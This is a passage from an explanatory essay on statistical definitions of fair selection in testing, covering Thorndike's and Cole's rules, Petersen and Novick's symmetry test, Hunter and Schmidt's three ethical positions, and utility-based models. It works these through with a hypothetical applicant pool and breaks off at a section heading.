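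Setting the pass mark is a similar choice, and the success rates cannot justify it because they depend on where the mark is set. Raising the mark by one standard deviation reduces the minority's share under Thorndike's rule from 13 places to 10. Lowering it by the same amount would increase that share to 17, because 84 percent of the majority and 69 percent of the minority would then succeed. A college that wants to train as many adequate nurses as possible has a reason to choose the lower mark, while one that trains surgeons may want the higher.

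Someone must also decide which groups to compare. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Guion's 1966 warning about the "scientific difficulty of establishing clear yardsticks" for classifying people by race. They add that the early literature was mostly about race and rarely about sex. Official categories make the task easier but do not settle it. Camilli notes that the Asian American and Pacific Islander category includes 43 ethnic groups speaking more than 100 languages and dialects.

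Suppose the 100 minority applicants in the pool belong to two communities of 50, and 23 people in one and 8 in the other would succeed. If the college treats the communities as separate groups, Thorndike's rule gives them about 10 and 3 places. If it treats them as one group, the rule requires 13 places in total, and any split between the communities satisfies it.

### Accuracy as a neutral default

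One objection to the argument is that the regression criterion needs no special value judgment. Tests exist to predict performance, so a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted performance is only using the test for its purpose. On this view, anyone who wants a different rule must justify it. In 1980, according to Camilli, the psychologist Arthur Jensen made the related argument that every alternative to ranking people by performance is a quota.

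In Su's analysis, a college that follows the regression criterion or the equal-risk rule acts as if each kind of mistake were equally bad in both groups. Rejecting a minority applicant who would have succeeded counts the same as rejecting a majority applicant who would have succeeded, and likewise for admitting applicants who fail. By the same method, Su finds that Thorndike's and Cole's rules implicitly give more weight to a group that performs less well on average and whose outcomes the test predicts less accurately.

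The data do not establish that mistakes do equal harm whichever group the applicant belongs to, though the assumption is attractive and many people would call it impartial. Suppose a medical school serves a region where few doctors speak the minority's language. It might reasonably think that losing a capable minority applicant does more harm than losing a capable majority one. Another school might think that weighing the losses differently wrongs the majority applicant. The two schools could agree on every regression line and every prediction. Darlington proposed openly choosing a bonus for one group. Under that proposal, the second school's policy is a bonus of zero, and someone has to choose zero just as they would any other number.

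The difference in accuracy is also small in the pool. With the common cutoff, the college makes the right decision about roughly 322 of the 500 applicants, counting both those it admits who succeed and those it rejects who would have failed. With equal selection rates, it makes about 318 right decisions. A college that cares only about accuracy should prefer the common cutoff, but one with any other aim must decide whether that aim is worth about four more mistakes, and measuring accuracy more precisely will not help it decide.

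It is also not always clear which predictions a fair test should get right. Borsboom and colleagues point out that reversing a regression can reverse the verdict about bias. Suppose the minority's average outcome in the pool were −0.6 instead of −0.5. The majority's regression line would then overpredict minority applicants' outcomes by 0.1, which suggests that the test slightly favors them. But predicting scores from outcomes with the same data would show that minority applicants score 0.7 lower than majority applicants who perform equally well, which suggests that the test is biased against the minority.

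A college can answer that it knows applicants' scores but not their outcomes when it makes its decision, so it needs predictions from score to outcome. This is a good reason for the college to prefer that direction, but it does not explain why the college's position should decide what is fair to an applicant, who may care more about whether the test detects her ability. Borsboom and colleagues add that the choice of outcome, and of when to measure it, is to a significant extent arbitrary. Using first-year grades may lead to a different conclusion from using final grades if some students need a year to catch up.

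The objection is right that accuracy has a special place in the dispute. Hardly anyone thinks a college should ignore how well its students will do, whereas many people reject proportional shares altogether. But even a value everyone shares must be weighed against others. Camilli's list of common criticisms of quotas begins with their conflict with an American ideal of fairness to individuals. That ideal is a serious moral reason to rank people by predicted performance.

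### Fair rejection as well as fair selection

Petersen and Novick tried another way to narrow the choice. In a 1976 article in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, they asked whether each rule was still satisfied when applied to rejection and failure instead of selection and success. They thought a rule was flawed if this reversal changed its cutoffs.

Thorndike's rule requires the ratio of selection rate to success rate to be the same in every group. Turned around, it requires the ratio of rejection rate to failure rate to be the same, where the failure rate is the share of applicants who would not reach the pass mark. Let s be a group's selection rate and p its success rate. The two requirements are

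s = k × p

1 − s = m × (1 − p)

with the same k and the same m for every group. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

1 − m = (k − m) × p

The left side is the same for every group, so the right side must be too. If the groups have different success rates, k must equal m. The right side is then zero, so k and m must both be 1. Thorndike's rule therefore holds in both directions only if each group's selection rate equals its success rate, or if all the groups have the same success rate.

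Neither condition holds in the pool. Thorndike's cutoffs admit 21.7 percent of the majority and 13.4 percent of the minority, which leads to these ratios:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate / success rate | .433 | .433 |
| Rejection rate / failure rate | 1.57 | 1.25 |

By the second row, the college rejects too many majority applicants and too few minority applicants. It cannot correct this by following the reversed rule instead. The minority makes up 69 of the 269 applicants who would fail, or 25.7 percent. To give it that share of the 400 rejections, the college would have to reject about 103 minority applicants, but only 100 applied. The conflict would disappear if the college had 231 places, because it could then match each group's selection rate to its success rate.

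Predictive parity has the same problem. At the cutoffs that satisfy it in the pool, the people selected from each group succeed at the same rate, but 58 percent of rejected majority applicants and 71 percent of rejected minority applicants would fail. Cole's criterion comes much closer to holding for both selection and rejection in the pool, but not when the test predicts better for one group than for the other. Camilli accepts Petersen and Novick's verdict and calls all three rules "internally inconsistent".

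The equal-risk rule passes the test. At any score, the chance of failure is 100 percent minus the chance of success, so an employer that sets the same minimum chance of success for everyone also sets the same maximum risk of failure.

Petersen and Novick also considered rules that impose both requirements. One was equalized odds, which combines Cole's criterion with its reverse. Another required the same success rate among the people selected from each group and the same failure rate among those rejected. Petersen and Novick recommended neither, arguing that both needed unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in this reasoning. Petersen and Novick had wrongly claimed that equalized odds requires groups to have equal success rates.

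Equalized odds can hold even when two groups have different success rates, as a small example shows. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would succeed in the first group and 30 in the second. In both groups, the college admits 80 percent of those who would succeed and 10 percent of those who would fail, so equalized odds holds exactly. The college admits 40 successes and 5 failures from the first group, and 24 successes and 7 failures from the second.

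The proof about Thorndike's rule does not apply to equalized odds, because Thorndike's rule compares everyone selected with everyone who would succeed, and those two sets contain different people. Equalized odds considers those who would succeed and those who would fail separately, and changing how many people would succeed or fail does not change anyone's chance of selection within either category. Petersen and Novick were partly right about unusual circumstances, since a single cutoff for each group will rarely meet both conditions exactly. But a college can meet both by making some decisions at random, as Hardt and colleagues later showed.

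### Whether symmetry is itself a value

Requiring every fair rule to work in both directions would not settle the choice. Equal selection rates meet this requirement, because a college that selects 20 percent of each group also rejects 80 percent of each. In the pool, the equal-risk rule gives the minority 4 places, equalized odds gives it about 16, and equal selection rates give it 20. The requirement eliminates some rules between the individualist and proportional standards but still allows an individualist rule and a proportional one.

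Symmetry is desirable because a college makes one decision about each applicant, to select or reject them. If a rule produces different results depending on whether it is stated in terms of selection or rejection, its supporters should be able to explain why they chose one over the other.

Cole's supporters can consistently require equal chances for applicants who could do the work without requiring them for applicants who would fail, because on her view the second group has no similar claim to a place. A hospital might reason the same way about a screening test. It could insist that the test detect a disease equally often among the people who have it in each of two groups, but accept more false alarms in one group if a cheap second test would correct them. People who think that applicants who would fail also deserve equal chances will want both requirements. They disagree with Cole about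 who has a claim to equal treatment, and both positions are logically consistent.

Thorndike's rule is harder to defend in this way. Its supporters can say that applicants want places, so distributing places fairly matters more than distributing rejections fairly. But the rule counts every place a group receives, including those that go to people who fail. It is not obvious why a group's places should be proportional to the number of its members who would succeed, while its rejections need not be proportional to the number who would fail. Someone who believes that groups are entitled to shares may have an answer, but it will depend on that belief.

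Calling Thorndike's rule "internally inconsistent" is therefore too strong. For the pool, the rule gives one pair of cutoffs and one set of 100 people. Only someone who accepts both the rule and its reverse faces a contradiction, and the requirement to accept both is an additional premise that needs its own defense.

In addition to using logic, Petersen and Novick argued that institutions should assign a value to each possible result and choose the cutoffs with the highest expected value. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote a passage in which Novick and Petersen saw "high social utility in equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage".

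## Hunter and Schmidt's three ethical positions

In 1976, the same year as Petersen and Novick's article, Hunter and Schmidt published *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions of Test Bias*, which examined the moral views behind the criteria. They observed that Cleary, Thorndike and Darlington had each reached an ethical conclusion without making its basis clear. This omission matters because more than one ethical position is defensible. Hunter and Schmidt described three, which they considered incompatible.

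### Two kinds of individualism and a claim to shares

Under unqualified individualism, an institution should use all the valid information it has to predict each applicant's performance and select the people with the highest predictions. Hunter and Schmidt present this as the classic American policy of giving a job to the person best qualified for it. An employer can violate it by ignoring a better predictor, as when it hires on appearance despite having a valid ability test, or by using a good predictor in a less accurate equation than it could. Group membership counts as information like any other, so the employer must use it whenever it improves the predictions. The best argument for this is that an applicant has a real complaint if an employer knowingly underestimates her and hires someone with weaker prospects.

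Qualified individualism has the same aim but forbids using race, sex, religion or national origin as predictors, even when they are valid. Hunter and Schmidt trace this position to the country's constitutional opposition to discrimination on such grounds, which qualified individualists treat as an ethical command. Unqualified individualists take "discriminate" to mean treating people unfairly, while qualified individualists take it to mean treating people differently because of their group.

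The quota position rests on political claims rather than predictions of performance. Hunter and Schmidt note that most companies and colleges owe their existence to a state or city, so some people expect them to act in ways that suit its population. On this view, if a city is 45 percent black and 55 percent white, selecting people in any other ratio is politically biased against one group. Each politically well-defined group may ask for its fair share of the positions the state controls, and that share need not depend on predicted performance. The argument is most convincing for a police force or a state university, which everyone's taxes support. It is harder to extend to a private firm that the city only allows to operate.

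Hunter and Schmidt did not pick a winner. They conceded that they could not agree on a definition of fairness even between themselves.

### When group membership improves a prediction

The two kinds of individualism give the same answer until group membership helps to predict the outcome. Suppose a college uses a test with scores from 0 to 100 to predict grades from 0 to 4. Applicants come in equal numbers from two groups, A and B, whose scores have the same average and spread. But at any given score, members of Group B go on to earn grades that are 0.3 lower:

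Group A: predicted grade = 1.00 + 0.03 × score

Group B: predicted grade = 0.70 + 0.03 × score

If the college ignores groups, the best line runs midway between these two, at 0.85 + 0.03 × score. Two applicants, Alice and Bella, compete for the last place:

| | Group | Score | Prediction from her own group's line | Prediction from the common line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A | 70 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
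| Bella | B | 75 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

An unqualified individualist must admit Alice, while a qualified individualist must admit Bella, knowing that the common line predicts 0.15 too high for her group and 0.15 too low for Alice's. The loss of accuracy is small on average. If the standard error around each group's own line is 0.60, the standard error around the common line is about 0.62. But the common line's predictions are consistently too high for one group and too low for the other, which is what Cleary meant by bias.

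Neither kind of individualism consistently favors minorities. In Cole's Case A, where the minority's line is higher than the majority's, an unqualified individualist gives the minority 20 places and a qualified individualist gives it 4. The qualified individualist's selection lowers the average outcome of the class from about 0.70 to 0.67. If the minority's line were 0.2 below the majority's, the unqualified individualist would give the minority 2 places and the qualified individualist would still give it 4.

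Most studies of black students have found something closer to the second case. Someone who defends ranking by test score for its accuracy should therefore be willing to lower the predictions for black applicants because of their race. Anyone who finds that unacceptable already limits the pursuit of accuracy, and so holds qualified individualism or a position even further from unqualified individualism.

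### What it means to judge an individual

A qualified individualist has to explain what is wrong with using race if it improves predictions. The usual answer is that a college should judge people as individuals, but every statistical prediction puts people into classes. The college expects Alice to earn a 3.10 based on how earlier students from her group with her score performed. If it ignores her group, it still judges her by the record of other people who scored 70.

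Nobody can earn or change their race, whereas a test score partly reflects effort. But the difference between inborn and acquired traits is not the same as the difference between groups and individuals. Many people regard their sex or ethnic origin as more central to who they are than their test score.

The same gap exists in American constitutional law. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson observes that the Supreme Court objects to treating people as instances of racial types but has said almost nothing about what it means to treat someone as an individual. He looks for an answer in the philosophical foundations of that idea. If treating someone as an individual is a matter of respect, as his title suggests, a college might owe Bella attention to what she has done with her life, such as the courses she chose and the work she put into them. That would be a reason to collect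 more information about her, but it would not by itself show that the college must never use race in a prediction, since her race may help the college understand how difficult those choices were for her.

Qualified individualism also has a technical difficulty, because group membership can affect a prediction even when no one records it. Suppose the same two lines hold, but Group A averages 70 on the test and Group B averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. A single line fitted to both groups then has a slope of 0.0375 instead of 0.03. High scorers more often belong to Group A, whose members earn higher grades for reasons the test does not measure, so the slope includes part of the effect of group membership.

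The distortion from leaving race out of the prediction equation does not change anyone's rank if the college uses a single test. If the college also uses interviews, it will give the test too much weight and the interviews too little. It could correct this by including group membership when it fits the equation and then assigning every applicant the same value for it. No applicant's prediction would depend on her own group, but the college would have used racial data to build the equation. Hunter and Schmidt's qualified individualist uses one overall line and ignores race, which leaves the distortion in place. Someone who wants to remove it has to decide whether the ban on using race covers only an applicant's own prediction or also the research used to build the equation.

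### The five definitions

Hunter and Schmidt compare the three positions with five statistical definitions of fairness. They read Cleary's regression criterion as an attempt to avoid the dispute between the two kinds of individualism. If one regression line fits both groups, group membership adds nothing to the prediction and nobody has to decide whether to use it. But if the lines differ, Cleary's approach requires separate lines, which amounts to using race as a predictor. They therefore classify her position as unqualified individualism, though she may prefer tests that a qualified individualist could also accept.

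Hunter and Schmidt add that a test that passes Cleary's check would rarely satisfy a supporter of quotas. The groups would also need the same average and spread of scores, and the applicants would have to mirror the population.

Thorndike's rule belongs with quotas in Hunter and Schmidt's scheme because it assigns places to groups before it considers any individual's prospects, but the fit is imperfect. The rule gives the minority 13 places in the pool of 500, a figure that depends on how many minority applicants would succeed. A city that wants its workforce to mirror its population would use the minority's share of the population instead. If better schooling raised the minority's success rate to the majority's, Thorndike's figure would rise to 20, while the share based on population would not change. His rule rests on a claim about a group's performance, which someone could accept while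 rejecting the political argument for quotas. Hunter and Schmidt's classification is still right about who loses. A majority applicant with better prospects loses a place to a minority applicant, and an individualist of either kind will object.

Darlington's third definition requires that people with the same outcome have the same average score in every group. This seems reasonable if the outcome represents a person's real ability and the score is an effect of that ability, because any remaining difference between groups must then come from the test. Hunter and Schmidt doubted this causal picture. A student takes the admissions test before she earns her grades, and her grades depend on many things besides the ability the test measures.

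Suppose that the test in the pool measures reasoning perfectly, and that grades depend on reasoning as well as health, luck and effort, which do not differ between the groups. Minority applicants whose grades are exactly at the pass mark would still score, on average, three quarters of a standard deviation lower on the test than majority applicants with the same grades. More of them would have reached the mark through good luck or hard work, because fewer of their group started with high reasoning scores. The test would therefore fail Darlington's third definition even though it had no measurement error.

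The definition makes more sense when the outcome already exists. An employer might give its current typists a typing test and compare their scores with the speed of their daily work. If equally fast typists from two groups score differently, that points to a fault in the test. The correlations could be identical to those in the college example, so to tell the two cases apart, the employer has to know what the test measures and what the work requires.

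A college that applies the third definition needs separate cutoffs for each group. An individualist would accept these only if they improved the college's predictions, and in the pool they do not, so the definition falls on the quota side of the scheme. The fourth definition, which requires that group and score be uncorrelated, is more clearly on the quota side because it leads to equal selection rates.

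Darlington's own proposal, an openly chosen bonus for one group, is harder to classify. It resembles a quota because whoever chooses the bonus is likely to consider how many people it will let in. But that number can change with the applicants' scores. A bonus of half a standard deviation gives the minority about 10 places in the pool. If the next year's minority applicants averaged half a standard deviation higher, the same bonus would give them 20, while a quota of 10 would still give them 10.

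### The unreliable test

Hunter and Schmidt's main technical objection to the regression criterion is that random measurement error in the scores can by itself put the lower-scoring group's regression line below the other group's, so that by Cleary's definition the test is biased in the lower-scoring group's favor. Robert Linn and Charles Werts had raised the problem of measurement error in 1971.

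The reason is that random error makes a high score partly a matter of luck. When two people from different groups both score well, the one from the lower-scoring group is more likely to have been lucky, so her best prediction is lower. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences in ability. To receive the same prediction, a member of the lower-scoring group needs a score that is higher by

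[(1 − reliability) / reliability] × difference in average ability

If the groups' average abilities are one unit apart and a unit of ability raises the outcome by 0.5, the results are:

| Reliability | Gap between the regression lines | Extra score needed |
|---|---|---|
| .9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| .8 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| .5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With a poor test, the extra score required of applicants from the lower-scoring group is as large as the real difference between the groups. An unqualified individualist must impose it, because a separate regression line for each group gives the most accurate predictions available. Yet two applicants with the same ability would then receive different predictions on average, only because they came from different groups. A qualified individualist avoids this by using one line for both groups, but that line overpredicts the performance of the lower-scoring group.

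Better measurement reduces the disagreement. If the college tested everyone four times and averaged the scores, reliability would rise from .8 to .94, and the extra score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06. Group membership had improved the predictions only because the college knew too little about each person. A qualified individualist accused of wasting information can therefore reply that a college should measure the applicant more carefully before it considers her race.

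A researcher can estimate how much of the gap between two regression lines comes from unreliable scores. She still has to decide whether fairness concerns the ability or the score, which Hunter and Schmidt treat as an ethical question.

### Whether knowing the causes would settle the choice

Hunter and Schmidt concluded that any attempt to define fair use by statistics alone, without studying what the measures mean and what causes the results, was "doomed to failure". In their view, a statistical definition still makes assumptions about causes but leaves them unstated.

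Causal knowledge can certainly change who should get in. Return to Alice and Bella, and suppose that researchers discover why Group B earns lower grades. Students who hold a job during term earn 0.5 less than others with the same score, and 80 percent of Group B hold one, compared with 20 percent of Group A. That difference of 60 percentage points accounts for the whole gap of 0.3. The college can now replace group membership with a question about jobs:

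No job: predicted grade = 1.10 + 0.03 × score

Job: predicted grade = 0.60 + 0.03 × score

If neither applicant will have a job, the equation predicts 3.35 for Bella and 3.20 for Alice, so an unqualified individualist who had chosen Alice must now choose Bella. A qualified individualist can use the same equation because it does not include group membership, so the two individualists no longer have a reason to disagree about which applicant should get the place.

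But a college that uses the equation will also favor applicants who do not need to earn money. If Bella needs a job to pay her rent, her prediction drops to 2.85 and she loses the place to Alice. People who accept the same causal account can still disagree about this result. Some will think it follows from the best prediction. Others will think that a college should not count poverty against an applicant, or that it should offer her a grant and predict her grades as if she had no job. Supporters of quotas may add that Group B's poverty is the result of past injustice.

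Different causes would lead to different remedies. If instructors had graded Group B unfairly, people holding any of the three positions would have a reason to correct the grades, because even an unqualified individualist wants to predict real performance. If the test were unreliable, the college could test applicants again. If Group B had gone to worse schools, an individualist could support better schools and still rank this year's applicants by their predictions, but someone who believes that the college owes compensation could not accept that ranking. Causal research settles disputes that rest on a mistake about the facts, and it can end the conflict between the two kinds of individualism when it finds a variable that replaces group membership in the predictions. The college must still decide which causes of poor performance should count against an applicant.

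### Whether there are only three positions

The scheme combines the questions of whether an institution must select the people with the highest predicted performance and whether it may use group membership to predict performance. Both kinds of individualist answer yes to the first question but disagree about the second. Everyone who answers no to the first is classed as a supporter of quotas, although people can reject ranking by predicted performance for reasons unrelated to the share of places each group receives.

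Some philosophers argue that employers should often hold a lottery among all sufficiently qualified candidates, because each has an equal moral claim to meaningful work. Suppose the college regards everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of success as qualified. About 200 majority and 16 minority applicants meet this standard, with scores of 0 or more, and a lottery among them would fill the 100 places with about 93 majority applicants and 7 minority applicants. About 66 of those admitted would succeed, compared with 76 if the college ranked applicants by predicted success. The lottery ignores groups and treats all qualified applicants alike, so it is individualist in an ordinary sense, but it fits neither of Hunter and Schmidt's two individualist positions.

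Equality of opportunity is also difficult to place. Cole presented her criterion as an equal opportunity model for potentially successful applicants, and it protects their claims, not those of a political group. Under Hunter and Schmidt's scheme, it counts as a quota because it needs separate cutoffs. Yet the minority's share isn't set in advance but depends on the quality of the test. If the test became perfect, the college could identify everyone who would succeed and give them all the same chance, and the minority's share would fall from 16 places to 13. A population quota would stay the same. Cole's view fits the third position less well than it would fit a fourth, which gives priority to the chances of capable individuals.

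The border between qualified individualism and a preference for one group is also unclear. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that an algorithm has no single correct form, since its builders make many choices while developing it. People who wrongly assume that it does see any attention to group fairness as a departure from that form. If builders remove an arbitrary obstacle that holds one group back, they make the process fairer for everyone and need not be favoring anyone.

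The choice between two tests shows the strength and limits of this argument. Suppose the college can replace its test with one that predicts equally well within each group, with a correlation of .5, but on which the groups' averages differ by only half a standard deviation. With one cutoff for everyone, the minority would get about 10 places instead of 4. The college would not record anyone's race when making decisions, so its procedure would seem to satisfy a qualified individualist.

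An unqualified individualist would use separate lines with the new test and still give the minority 4 places. A common cutoff on the new test has the same effect as adding half a point to every minority applicant's score on the old one. If the college chose the new test because it measures the skills that its courses need, the change seems to remove an obstacle. If the college chose it only to admit more minority students, a critic could call it a hidden bonus. Over all 500 applicants, the old test is slightly more accurate, with a correlation of .53 compared with .52, but only because it reflects more of the difference between the groups. Hunter and Schmidt's definition of qualified individualism does not determine whether a college has to keep the old test for that reason.

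### Later uses of the scheme

Arthur Jensen adopted the three positions in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), a long defense of tests against the charge of bias. He distinguished bias, a statistical property of a test, from fairness, which depends on how people use the test and on their philosophy of selection. This distinction agrees with Hunter and Schmidt's view that statistics alone cannot define fair use, and it let Jensen defend tests as measuring instruments without claiming to have settled who should get a job. But he also argued that every alternative to ranking by performance is a quota, which leaves only two options. His argument therefore applies the objections against a fixed number of places to a lottery among qualified applicants or an open bonus, even where those objections are not relevant.

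Camilli (2006) cites Jensen for unqualified individualism when discussing what equality requires. He notes that some people think fairness demands more than competition under impartial rules, and that from their perspective this form of individualism "lacks the moral impetus for promoting social change". The criticism accurately describes qualified individualism too, since under both positions it doesn't matter how applicants acquired their abilities. But an individualist can reply that a rule for filling places need not promote social change, which schools and taxes can do instead.

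Camilli contrasts fair competition with two wider ideas of equality that the National Research Council committee discussed in 1989. The first is that people with similar talents should have similar chances in life. The second, which the committee called much more radical, is that society should give all children the same material and cultural advantages while their talents develop. A college cannot achieve either by moving a cutoff, because both depend heavily on what happens before anyone applies.

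He also reports a worry of Michael Young, the British writer who coined "meritocracy" in 1958 as a term of abuse. Young argued in 2001 that ability was once scattered more or less at random across the social classes, but that selection by a narrow definition of merit could concentrate it in a few classes and separate potential leaders, artists and scientists from the communities they came from. An institution could follow either form of individualism without error while this happened, because both rank each year's applicants as they are.

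## Expressing the values as numbers

Many colleges want both high performance and a reasonable share of places for the minority, and would give up some of one to get more of the other. Hunter and Schmidt's three positions do not specify how much to give up. From 1971 onward, several American psychologists proposed that institutions state this trade-off openly as a number and calculate their cutoffs from it.

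### Darlington's bonus

Darlington's version needs only one number, k. The college decides how much better a majority applicant would have to perform to be as desirable as a minority applicant. It then ranks everyone by

predicted outcome − k × C

where C is 1 for majority applicants and 0 for minority applicants. If k is zero, the college follows the regression criterion.

Cole worked out the results for a k of 0.5, which makes a minority student with average grades as desirable as a majority student whose grades are half a standard deviation higher. In the pool of 500, this k is worth a full point on the test and gives the minority 20 places. In her Case A, where the minority does as well as the majority despite lower scores, the same k gives the minority 46 places. In Case D, where the test predicts poorly for the minority, it gives the minority about 5 places, compared with 17 under Cole's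 own criterion.

In 1976, Darlington still argued that policymakers should set the preference, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection* (Roach, 1984), a review for the US Air Force. He feared that rules like Thorndike's and Cole's would mix technical and political arguments until "half the participants cannot understand half the arguments". He also offered a simple graphical method that people without technical training could use to decide how many minority applicants to admit.

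### Utilities for the four results

Darlington's bonus is the same whether the student succeeds or fails. A college that mainly wants more minority graduates needs a way to value success and failure separately. Petersen introduced a version of a model that does this in 1974, and Alan Gross and Su published theirs in 1975. *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection* (Petersen, 1976) developed Gross and Su's model further. It is called the threshold utility model because an outcome's value depends only on whether the person reaches the pass mark.

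The college begins by giving a utility, a number for how good or bad it judges a result to be, to each of the four possible results in each group. Only two differences affect its decisions. One is the gain from admitting instead of rejecting a person who would succeed, and the other is the loss from admitting instead of rejecting a person who would fail. If places are unlimited, the college should admit anyone whose chance of success is at least

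loss from a failure / (gain from a success + loss from a failure)

Suppose the college counts each success as a gain of 1 and each failure as a loss of 1, but counts a minority student's success as 1.5. The lowest acceptable chance of success is then 50 percent for the majority and 1 / 2.5, or 40 percent, for the minority. In the pool, 200 majority and 29 minority applicants meet these standards.

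With only 100 places, the college has to be stricter. It calculates the expected gain from each applicant, where p is the applicant's chance of success:

majority: p − (1 − p)

minority: 1.5 × p − (1 − p)

It then fills the places in order of expected gain, highest first. The last majority applicant admitted has a 67 percent chance of success, and the last minority applicant has a 54 percent chance. Each has an expected gain of about 0.35. These cutoffs admit 88 majority and 12 minority applicants.

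Petersen and Novick recommended this model in 1976, after finding that Thorndike's and Cole's rules failed their test of symmetry between selection and rejection. According to Roach, they thought its advantage was that it required "an explicit public statement of utilities". They accepted the regression criterion and the equal-risk rule as special cases of the general approach. In a reply to their critics the same year, they replaced the sharp pass mark with an S-shaped curve, so that utility rises smoothly with performance. A student who falls just short of the mark then counts for almost as much as one who just reaches it.

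### What each criterion implies

One can also work backward from the cutoffs that a criterion produces to the utilities that would lead a college to choose them. The table shows these utilities for the pool. The last column assumes that a failure is equally bad in both groups, and that a success in the majority group gains as much as a failure loses.

| Criterion | Lowest accepted chance of success, minority | Lowest accepted chance of success, majority | Darlington's k | Value of a minority success, if a majority success counts as 1 |
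|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression criterion | .66 | .66 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Constant ratio criterion | .53 | .67 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| Cole's criterion | .50 | .68 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| Equal selection rates | .46 | .69 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, a college that adopts equal selection rates acts as if losing a capable minority applicant were about twice as bad as losing a capable majority one. People who like the rule may disagree about whether that ratio is reasonable or too high, but they have a definite number to discuss.

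But the cutoffs alone do not show why a college values a minority place more highly. The college may value minority graduates more than majority graduates. It would choose the same 100 people, however, if it counted successes equally for both groups but treated a minority student's failure as only about a sixth as bad as a majority student's. It would also choose them if it counted both successes and failures equally for the two groups but added a bonus of 0.45 for every minority student admitted, because it valued having minority students at the college.

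These policies give different results when circumstances change. With 200 places instead of 100, a college that counted a minority success as double would admit about 33 minority applicants. One that discounted minority failures would admit about 52, and one that gave the flat bonus would admit about 40. An institution therefore has to decide what it values, even if several policies would give it the same class this year.

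The weights implied by a criterion also depend on the applicants. Su calculated the lowest accepted chances of success in Cole's five cases, then swapped the two groups' data and calculated them again. In Case D, Cole's criterion accepts minority applicants with a 25 percent chance of success but requires 73 percent from majority applicants. If failures count equally, this makes a minority success worth nearly five times as much as a majority one. After the swap, minority applicants need a 70 percent chance and majority applicants only 24 percent. Su concludes that a college that never states its utilities may adopt a rule whose implied utilities conflict with its own goals.

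Supporters of these rules can reply that the weights misrepresent their view. Someone who accepts Cole's criterion thinks that capable people should have equal chances, not that a minority student's success is worth 1.7 times as much as anyone else's. To her, the weight is only a by-product of the cutoffs needed to provide those chances. Richard Sawyer, James Cole and Nancy Cole called Thorndike's rule, Cole's criterion and predictive parity "group parity models" in 1976. Parity is a relation between groups, whereas the threshold model adds up the value of results one applicant at a time. A college could include equality between the groups as a separate item in its utilities, but this would require a more complicated model than Gross and Su's.

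This reply convincingly describes what supporters of parity believe. But a college that equalizes chances in Case D still rejects majority applicants with a 70 percent chance of success and admits minority applicants with a 30 percent chance. The implied weights show the size of that sacrifice, even to people who would never describe their values as weights.

Finding the values behind an institution's past decisions is harder. Su applied the reverse calculation to four colleges of the City University of New York, using data from 1970, but did not know which predictors the admissions office had used. If an office had relied on an interview that Su's data omitted, applicants who seemed weak in the data might have looked strong to the people who admitted them.

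### Whose gains and losses

The psychologist Lee Cronbach helped bring decision theory into testing with a 1957 book he wrote with Goldine Gleser. In *Equity in Selection*, his 1976 paper on psychometrics and political philosophy, he agreed that the theory could make positions more precise. But he warned, in a line Roach quotes, that "Utility theory cannot be expected to crank out a just answer".

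Cronbach described ten indices of fair selection. By each index's standard, selection is fair if the index has the same value in every group. Four concern the employer's expected utility, which is highest when the employer hires the top-ranked applicants. Four concern the applicant's expected utility, and two concern the group's, for people who care about the total benefit to their group. Cronbach simplified the applicant's payoffs to the value of being hired and the added value of succeeding in the job.

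His preferred index, equal marginal risk, is the number of additional successes divided by the number of additional hires when an employer hires slightly more people from a group. When each group has a single cutoff, this ratio is the chance of success of the last person hired, as shown in the table above.

In this pool, the answer depends heavily on whose utilities the college uses. Suppose a student who fails loses as much as a student who succeeds gains. The minority as a group would then benefit most if the college admitted every minority applicant with at least an even chance of success, about 16 people. Giving the group 30 places would make it worse off on balance. If students lost nothing by failing, however, the group would gain from every additional place.

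By the same measure, the majority has 200 applicants with at least an even chance, so it would like all 100 places. The college may have its own view, since it pays for teaching and may care more about failures than applicants do. Calculation can find the best policy for each party, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each party's interests.

### The cost in performance

Employers can try to express the trade-off in dollars. Roach traces this idea to Hubert Brogden, who showed in the 1940s how to estimate how much money a valid test saves. The estimate requires a dollar value for one standard deviation of job performance. If the pool consisted of job applicants and that value were $20,000 a year, hiring the 100 people with the highest predictions would bring in about $14,900 more per employee than hiring at random. With equal selection rates, the gain would be about $14,000.

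The difference is roughly $90,000 a year for 100 employees, or a little under $6,000 for each additional minority employee. The last exchange costs $10,000, because the employer gives up a candidate whose predicted outcome is half a standard deviation higher than that of the minority candidate hired instead. Darlington's k is thus the largest loss in performance that the employer will accept for one more minority employee.

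In 1977 Hunter, Schmidt and John Rauschenberger used a simulation to compare how four definitions of fairness would affect performance and the number of minority applicants selected. Ranking by predicted outcome always gives the highest expected performance, so the useful result of such a simulation is how much lower expected performance is under the other definitions. That loss varies with the quality of the test and the difference between the groups.

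Even the employer's side of the calculation is uncertain. Cronbach and Gleser called the estimation of costs the "Achilles' Heel" of using utilities in personnel decisions. A supervisor may be able to estimate how much more a good salesperson sells, but putting a dollar value on a good social worker is much harder. If one standard deviation is worth $5,000 instead of $20,000, the cost of equal selection rates falls by three quarters.

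### Where the numbers come from

Su proposed that a committee of faculty and students should set the utilities in a college, and a committee of personnel staff and managers in a business. Su recognized that people find it hard to say how many units an outcome is worth, and that they often give different answers when asked again. Methods for measuring preferences can make the answers more reliable, but researchers who use them often have to dismiss inconsistencies as "error". If a committee member values a minority success at 1.2 one week and 1.8 the next, the average of 1.5 may not reflect a settled view.

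The choice of committee members can also decide the result. Students may worry more about rejecting capable applicants, while faculty may worry more about teaching people who fail. If the committee includes few minority members, its average will mostly reflect the majority's opinion. Publishing the utilities lets outsiders object to them, an advantage over a formula with unstated values, but it does not make the utilities correct.

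### Asking the public

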